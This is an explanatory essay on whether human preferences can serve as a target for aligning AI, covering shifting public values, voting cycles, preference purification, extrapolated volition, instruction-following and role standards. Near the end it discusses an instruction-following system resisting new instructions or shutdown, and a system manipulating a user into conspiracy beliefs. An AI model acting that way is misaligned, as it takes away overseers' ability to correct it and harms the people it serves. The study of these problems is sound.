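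The rest of the advantage of pooling comes from ignoring real changes in individuals. If 10 people in 100 come to favour a policy and another 10 turn against it, the total stays the same. Someone setting a national policy may need only the total, but an agent that serves one of those 20 people needs to know that she changed her mind.

### A reversal in public values

Public values can also change a great deal. Since 1996, Gallup has asked Americans whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages, with the same rights as traditional marriages. The share who said it should rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 53 percent in 2011 and 71 percent in 2023, and was 68 percent in 2025.

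A rise of 44 points in 27 years averages 1.6 points a year, which Page and Shapiro would not have counted as a change. Public opinion can therefore look steady from year to year and still reverse within a generation. An AI system that had permanently adopted the majority view of 1996 would have been at odds with most Americans by 2011.

A population's values can shift even if no individual changes, because older people die and younger ones grow up with different views. That contributed to the change here, but the sociologist Dawn Baunach (2012) attributed most of the rise up to 2010 to people changing their minds. Many individuals held the same view throughout, so a target based on their own wishes would have been steadier for them than one based on the public's.

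Americans may well have valued fairness and family life all along and changed only their view of what these required. But many people on both sides appealed to these values in 1996, so a system built to serve those values would also have needed a way to decide what they implied, which is the question on which the public changed its mind.

### Majorities that go round in a circle

A group's preferences can also conflict at a single moment, as in the circular majority over pizza toppings. The same can happen when a panel decides whether a chatbot should answer risky medical questions freely, answer them with a warning, or refuse.

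| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Answer | Warn | Refuse |
| Ben | Warn | Refuse | Answer |
| Cara | Refuse | Answer | Warn |

By two votes to one, the panel prefers answering to warning, warning to refusing, and refusing to answering.

If the panel votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third option wins whichever two go first. For example, if the first vote is between answering and warning, refusing wins the second. Whoever arranges the votes can therefore pick the policy, much as whoever questioned the casino gamblers could get them to favor either bet by asking them to choose between the bets or to price them.

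More stable opinions would not solve this. If all three people keep their rankings for ten years, every poll will show the same three two-to-one majorities. Ordinary polls would rarely reveal the circle, because pollsters usually ask about one policy at a time.

Such cycles seem to be uncommon in practice. If every ranking of three options were equally likely, three voters would produce a cycle in 12 of 216 combinations, or 5.6 percent. A very large group would produce one about 8.8 percent of the time. One summary of 265 real elections includes 25 cycles (9.4 percent), but researchers are more likely to write about an election that contains one. Among 883 three-candidate contests drawn from the ballots of organisations that use ranked voting, 0.7 percent had a cycle.

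The figure is low partly because real rankings are not random. People often agree that the options lie along a line, such as from permissive to cautious, and like each option less the further it is from their favourite. Such preferences are called *single-peaked*. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if an odd number of voters all have single-peaked preferences along the same line, majority voting produces no cycle and the middle voter's favourite wins.

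Cara is the only panel member who likes the middle option least, perhaps because she thinks a warning gives people false confidence. Her favourite is the most cautious option. If discussion convinced her that a warning was at least safer than a free answer, she would rank the options refuse, warn, answer. Warning would then beat both other options by two votes to one. The cycle would end even though the three still disagreed about which option was best.

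Christian List and colleagues (2013) looked for this effect in Deliberative Polls, which bring randomly chosen people together to read balanced briefings, discuss an issue in small groups and question experts. Afterwards, more people's rankings fitted a common line. The increase was greater on issues that had received little public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. People did not generally agree more about which option was best.

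This suggests that deliberation makes cycles less likely, although it measures the condition that prevents cycles, not how often they occur. The effect may also depend on how willing people are to listen. In computer simulations by Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy (2021), discussion tended to create circular majorities when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions. Ann, Ben and Cara could discuss their preferences, but a developer who collects one click each from thousands of strangers cannot learn why someone like Cara dislikes warnings.

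### Danger to some members of the group

Even a stable and consistent goal based on a group's preferences may be bad for some of the group's members. A system that counts everyone's preferences also counts those of people who want to see others suffer. Suppose 999 members of a community would each gain 1 point of utility from seeing the remaining member publicly humiliated, and she would lose 500. The net gain is 999 − 500 = 499, so a system that maximises total utility would humiliate her. Making the system more intelligent would not prevent this, because it would be pursuing its goal correctly.

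Requiring everyone to agree does not remove the danger. If members must bargain over what the system does, those who would enjoy harming others can demand large concessions in return for not insisting on that harm. The same worry applies to proposals for a system that extrapolates the wishes of all humanity.

John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up utilities, wanted to leave out clearly antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy. That would protect the woman in the example, but somebody has to decide which preferences to exclude. Many Americans who opposed same-sex marriage in 1996 saw their view as a moral conviction, while the couples the law excluded had good reason to see it as harm. If that year's majority had written the rule, it would probably have allowed the preference against same-sex marriage to count.

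The objection supports giving each person special influence over how a system treats her, whatever target it has. That influence would need limits, since a person who could veto everything that affects her could refuse to pay taxes or to stay at home with a dangerous infection. The objection does not favour a powerful system with only one principal. Such a system would protect the woman if she were the principal, but it would give her wishes no weight if one of her tormentors were. If she were one of a group of principals, her wishes would have at least some weight.

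## Correcting, idealising or simply following one person's wishes

If each person has a special say in how an AI system treats her, the system needs a way to handle her inconsistent answers. It could help her correct them, work out what she would want under better conditions, or do whatever she wants at the moment. Its designers could also hold the system to the standards of a job instead of her wishes, as patients hold a doctor to the standards of medicine.

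### Choices that people revise

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, once corrected a choice of his own. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe the two situations he faced:

- Situation 1: $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing.
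- Situation 2: an 11 percent chance of $500,000, or a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million.

Savage took the certain $500,000 in the first situation and the chance of $2.5 million in the second, as many people do. He then imagined that a draw from 100 numbered tickets would decide every prize.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1, certain option | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
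| Situation 1, gamble | $0 | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| Situation 2, 11 percent option | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Situation 2, 10 percent option | $0 | $2.5 million | $0 |

In each situation, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option he takes, so they give him no reason to prefer either. The other 11 tickets offer the same choice in both situations. Savage decided he should therefore choose the same way both times, and in Situation 2 he switched to the 11 percent chance of $500,000. He wrote that he had "corrected an error". But switching in Situation 1 instead would also have satisfied his rule.

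Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people would do the same. They explained six rules to 110 participants, most of them students at Ohio State University. For each rule, participants decided whether to have it applied to a later choice, with real money at stake, or to make that choice themselves. About 85 percent adopted each rule, while only about 10 percent adopted its opposite, such as a rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must choose C over A.

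Adopting a rule did not help people follow it. Participants broke the rules they had adopted in 30 percent of cases and those they had rejected in 24 percent. The researchers then showed them each conflict on one screen and let them change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
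| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| A third option should not change the ranking of the first two | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Preferences should be transitive | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| A shared outcome should not matter (Savage's rule) | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Better odds of the larger prizes should win | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| The opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47 percent as choices that participants themselves regarded as mistakes. Participants left conflicts unresolved somewhat more often towards the end, possibly because some were tired.

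However, most people did not do as Savage did when their choices conflicted with his rule. In an online version with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31 percent of conflicts, but they changed them to fit its opposite at the same rate, so the revisions are poor evidence that anyone found the rule convincing.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. People revised significantly more often to fit the rule than to fit its opposite only for transitivity and the rule about third options. The researchers also tested the rule about third options on 451 new people online, who on average revised 21 percent of their conflicts to fit the rule and 7 percent to fit its opposite. The effect appeared again but was much smaller than in the laboratory. Of the online participants, 78 percent had adopted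 the rule and 51 percent its opposite, so at least 29 percent had adopted both. Many were probably not reading closely.

People may also have good reasons to break a rule. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) used gambles that offered such reasons, and left out the rules' absurd opposites in case they made the sensible rules look better. In one pair, both gambles had a 20 percent chance of €30, but the first had better overall odds because its chance of €9 was 42 percent, compared with 38 percent for the second. However, for 20 of the 100 numbers that could be drawn, the first paid nothing and the second paid €30, so someone who hates regret might choose the second.

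Of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify, people stood by nearly 70 percent and corrected the rest. Many patterns of behaviour did not clearly fit either group, so the 70 percent doesn't apply to inconsistent choices in general. For the rule in this example, deliberate violations did not clearly outnumber mistakes.

An AI agent that finds a conflict in Dana's answers has good reason to show it to her, but it should not assume that she will want to remove it. If she chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot, she may agree that something has to change, though the rule she broke doesn't determine whether she should change the choice or the price.

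### Which answer is the mistake?

Some economists hope to work out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning, attention or self-control, and to treat that as her real preference, an approach called *preference purification*. Infante and colleagues object that this assumes an "inner rational agent", a consistent chooser hidden behind a person's psychological errors, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

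In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who had received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Being told that one owns a mug seems a bad reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

In a second example, Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes either cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. To find his real preference, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If this does not settle which is better overall, he will still feel drawn to whichever is in front, and taking it is not an error of reasoning. He could force himself to adopt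 a fixed ranking, but because he would be making it up, it would not be evidence of what Joe wanted all along.

Defenders of purification reply that they don't need to assume an inner agent. If a woman cares about her health, binges on sugar and regrets it every time, her other attitudes are enough to show that the binges are mistakes. This seems right for her, and Infante and colleagues accept some similar cases, such as a household that pays more than it has to for identical electricity. But Joe has no regrets either way, and someone who picks the sure programme in one wording of the disease problem and the risky one in the other may have none either. She may agree that her answers should match and still have no reason to prefer either programme.

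An agent can help someone with inconsistent preferences without first making them consistent. Arbital gives the example of a customer whose preferences among three pizza toppings are circular. The agent could offer all three toppings at once, find out which the customer enjoys most, or explain the circularity and ask again. If the customer's answer then depends on how the agent explains it, the agent could let the customer pick and just make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous.

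### One choice and three explanations

An AI system might instead try to separate Dana's mistakes from her goals by watching what she does. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that observing behaviour isn't enough to separate them. The paper describes a person by a reward function, which scores what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases. The system observes only the behaviour that the two produce together.

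Suppose Dana picks the safer bet over the long shot. At least three pairs of goals and planners fit.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she picks |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet 1, long shot 0 | Takes the option with the highest score | Safer bet |
| Safer bet −1, long shot 0 | Takes the option with the lowest score | Safer bet |
| Safer bet 0, long shot 0 | Takes the safer bet whatever she wants | Safer bet |

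A helpful system would give her the safer bet in the first case, the long shot in the second, and either one in the third. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the same three constructions fit every choice she will ever make.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write the explanation out. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce Dana's behaviour, and the three in the table contain little else. A realistic account of her hopes, habits and fears would be longer, so a rule that favours simplicity would reject it. One could also turn the realistic account into its opposite, in which she wants the reverse of everything and always errs in the reverse direction, by adding little more than two minus signs. (The argument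 depends on the programming language being a reasonable one, which nobody has defined exactly.)

The result still applies if the system asks Dana what she wants, because her answers are behaviour too. The system needs an assumption that it can't learn from observation, for example that people usually mean what they say or that regret is a sign of error. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so people must already share many such assumptions.

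Hardly anyone would object to a system assuming that Dana is not trying to ruin her own life. The result matters more when two explanations of her behaviour are both sensible. If she turns down bets that would make money on average, she may hate losing money, or she may overestimate how much a loss would hurt. Her refusals fit both explanations, so whether the agent invests her savings depends on which one its designers assume.

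### What someone would want if she knew more

*Idealised preferences* are what a person would want with full information, more thought and fewer errors. Yudkowsky (2004) made the best-known proposal for using them in AI, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. Fred's *decision* is to take box A, while his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, which he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was.

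Idealising works well when a wish rests on a false belief about a plain fact, as Fred's does. It could also help Victor, whose wish for tenure rested partly on a false forecast.

Other questions would take Fred much further from himself. He is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and Yudkowsky asks what Fred would want the code of a safe AI to be. Fred would need years of education to answer, and might change a great deal in the process. Yudkowsky uses three terms for what can go wrong:

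- *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. Aneri might become a contented police officer or a contented conservation officer, depending on small accidents.
- *Muddle* is how far the person's wishes contradict themselves. Derek wants to be a poet until he is one, and then hates it.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. Fred would agree about box B at once. Other conclusions would take long education and argument, and some would make no sense to him at all.

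If L. A. Paul is right, a prospective parent can learn what parenthood is like only by having a child, which may also change what she wants. "What she would want if she knew" could then mean the wishes of the mother she would become, or those of her present self with the mother's knowledge somehow added. More information about her won't settle which is meant, so someone has to decide.

Yudkowsky thinks that a person helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, and that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He wants different precautions for a powerful AI system, which should need much stronger evidence to do something on behalf of a distant future self than to prevent something. If people's future selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, the system should not fill the world with cheesecake,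 but it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. When spread and muddle are too great, it should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who co-wrote Claude's constitution, has raised the objection that a person may reach different conclusions depending on how they reflect. Reading one set of arguments first may change someone so that they find the next set unconvincing. Yudkowsky grants something close to this when he writes that different possible versions of Fred would probably write different AIs. In the experiments on framing and anchoring, the order in which people considered reasons or payments changed their answers, which makes the objection plausible on a much smaller scale.

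If the route determines the result, whoever designs the route has a large influence on what "Fred's volition" turns out to be. Yudkowsky would reply that disagreement between the routes is spread, so the system should hold back. That makes the method safer, but it also leaves many of the questions people would want it for unanswered. Fred could choose the route himself, but his choice might depend on when and how the system asked him, as Aneri's answer would if her agent asked how much her later self should count.

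*One-step hypothetical preferences*, a later essay by Armstrong, suggests idealising a person's preferences only slightly. A system would estimate how someone would react to a brief question about something new to her, such as what rights a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have. Keeping the question short gives the system less power to change her values while measuring them. Armstrong still expects the answers to contradict one another more often than answers to familiar questions, depending on phrasing and timing, but he also expects them to contain a lot of information. These answers sound much like constructed preferences, which would then appear at the first step of idealising.

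### Extrapolating everyone together

Yudkowsky proposes extrapolating the volitions of all humanity and acting only where they *cohere*, meaning that many people strongly agree, few strongly disagree, and their wishes on the matter have little spread or muddle. A firm preference held by 10 percent of people could outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 percent. In Arbital's example, the system would prevent a rogue AI from killing people because nearly everyone wants to avoid that, but it would leave pizza toppings alone because people don't agree on them.

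Extrapolating many people's wishes instead of one person's reduces some problems. People may reach different conclusions on reflection, but only those that nearly all of them reach will count, so the chance features of any one person don't decide the result. The developers also have less opportunity to favour themselves, which is one of the proposal's main purposes.

But an error in the method would affect everyone in the same way. If the system led all thousand people through the same arguments in the same order, the order might make them agree, and their agreement would look like coherence. Distance probably grows too, since Yudkowsky wants the system to predict how people would have developed together and influenced one another.

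Extrapolating everyone's wishes also brings back the danger from a hostile minority. Arbital describes a version in which people bargain over what the system does, and a randomly chosen person decides everything if they fail to agree. Suppose that 99 percent of people would create a heaven for everyone, worth 1 to each person, and 1 percent would create a hell for everyone else, worth −100 to each of them. For an ordinary person, the expected value of failing to agree is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. She would do slightly better by accepting a deal worth 0 to her, in which the hostile 1 percent get everything else they want in return for a promise not to create the hell. Yudkowsky accepts that this is a decisive reason not to use a randomly chosen person as the fallback in bargaining.

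Most of Dana's requests to her agent are like the choice of pizza toppings. Humanity has no coherent volition about whether she should retire to Lisbon or Oslo, so a system built on this proposal would leave the decision to her. An agent that helps her decide still has to deal with her unstable wishes.

### Doing what the person wants now

In personal intent alignment, the system follows a person's instructions and intentions. It does what Dana wants now, so it doesn't need to predict what a wiser Dana would want. Seth Herd argues in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025) that developers will probably rely on some form of this approach for their first very capable systems, because they already train models to follow instructions and because it keeps them in control. Herd also wants the system to "do what I mean and check", which means predicting the results of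 a major request and confirming it before acting.

Under this approach, a change of mind is a new instruction. If Dana asks in March for a plan to retire in Lisbon, and in June for a plan to retire in Oslo, the agent stops looking at flats in Lisbon. It doesn't need a utility function that covers both months, or a theory of whether she was wiser in March or June. She has lost only some of the agent's time. Most of the instability in the earlier cases would do little harm if the agent took only steps the person could undo.

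Checking also removes some chance errors. Suppose Dana gives the wrong answer 27 percent of the time, with independent errors, and the agent acts only if two answers agree. Both will be right 53 percent of the time (0.73²) and both wrong 7 percent of the time (0.27²), so about 12 percent of the agreed answers will be wrong. Requiring a third matching answer would reduce this to about 5 percent, which is good enough for a restaurant booking but still high for the sale of a house, which Dana can't undo if she changes her mind.

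If the errors come from how the agent words its question, more checks won't help, because the agent words those too. The director of Joe's cafeteria can't give Joe what he would have chosen on his own, because some food has to be at the front of the counter and its placement affects what he picks. Dana's agent likewise has to describe her options somehow, so it can't simply follow a wish that its description helped to create.

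Some acts are reversible only in principle. Bob could stop reading conspiracy theories at any time, but once they have converted him he no longer wants to. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and following a person's wishes from moment to moment is closest to the one they call real-time. Under that objective, the system converts Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead.

Following present wishes also fails people who have asked for those wishes to be overridden, as patients with bipolar disorder do when they write directives for a future episode.

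Waiting several months before irreversible acts would remove some of these dangers, since the effect of a persuasive conversation had mostly faded by then in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. If Dana still wants to sell after that delay, and someone other than the agent words the final question, there is much less reason to think the agent talked her into it. But a delay of a few weeks may not be enough, and a patient with pneumonia can't wait even that long.

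Herd adds problems that would remain even if Dana always knew what she wanted. One is that a system trained to complete its latest instruction has a reason to prevent her from giving a new one if she changes her mind, because the new instruction would stop it from finishing. Herd suggests making openness to the next instruction more important than completing the current one. But such a system might resist being shut down, since it could then receive no further instructions. Herd therefore puts shutting down when told to first, staying open to new instructions second, and carrying out the latest instruction third. Herd admits that this feels like a clumsy hack, though current language models are fairly good at ranking several goals.

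The system must also identify its principal, recognise impostors, and have some rule for what to do if the principal dies or goes missing. Strangers may be able to trick it into obeying them. The principal may also be malicious, or foolish enough to cause a disaster by accident, a risk that grows as more people control powerful systems. Herd therefore thinks AI should follow instructions only until such systems have helped people work out how to give AI good values of its own.

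### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences as the target for all AI systems, not only general assistants. Each system would instead meet negotiated standards appropriate to its social role, so one with a narrow job would follow criteria for that job. They expect many AI systems with different standards, rather than one powerful system that serves humanity's combined preferences.

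This deals well with several of the earlier problems, because the rules need not depend on how someone answered a question on a particular day. The standards for a financial assistant could require it to describe both what a sale would save and what it would lose, and to wait before doing anything irreversible. They could also forbid it to feed Bob conspiracy theories, even if the converted Bob would approve of them.

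A good assistant still has to ask its user what she wants. Role-based standards govern how the assistant treats her wishes, but they don't determine the answer to questions such as whether Dana should live in Lisbon or Oslo.

Standards are also "oft-contested", as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say. Ronald Dworkin and Rebecca Dresser both want Margo's doctors to act as good doctors should, but they disagree about whether that means following her directive or giving her antibiotics. Telling an AI system to meet the standards of medicine would not settle her case until somebody resolved that disagreement. Negotiation might produce a rule, but the parties would include companies that profit from what users decide, and a panel can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

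The standards of a role can change as public values do. When Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about 90 percent preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. In a similar survey in the late 1970s, 97 percent preferred to tell them. Both groups presumably thought they were acting as good doctors should. A medical system permanently fixed to the 1961 standards would have kept hiding the diagnosis from patients who wanted to know.
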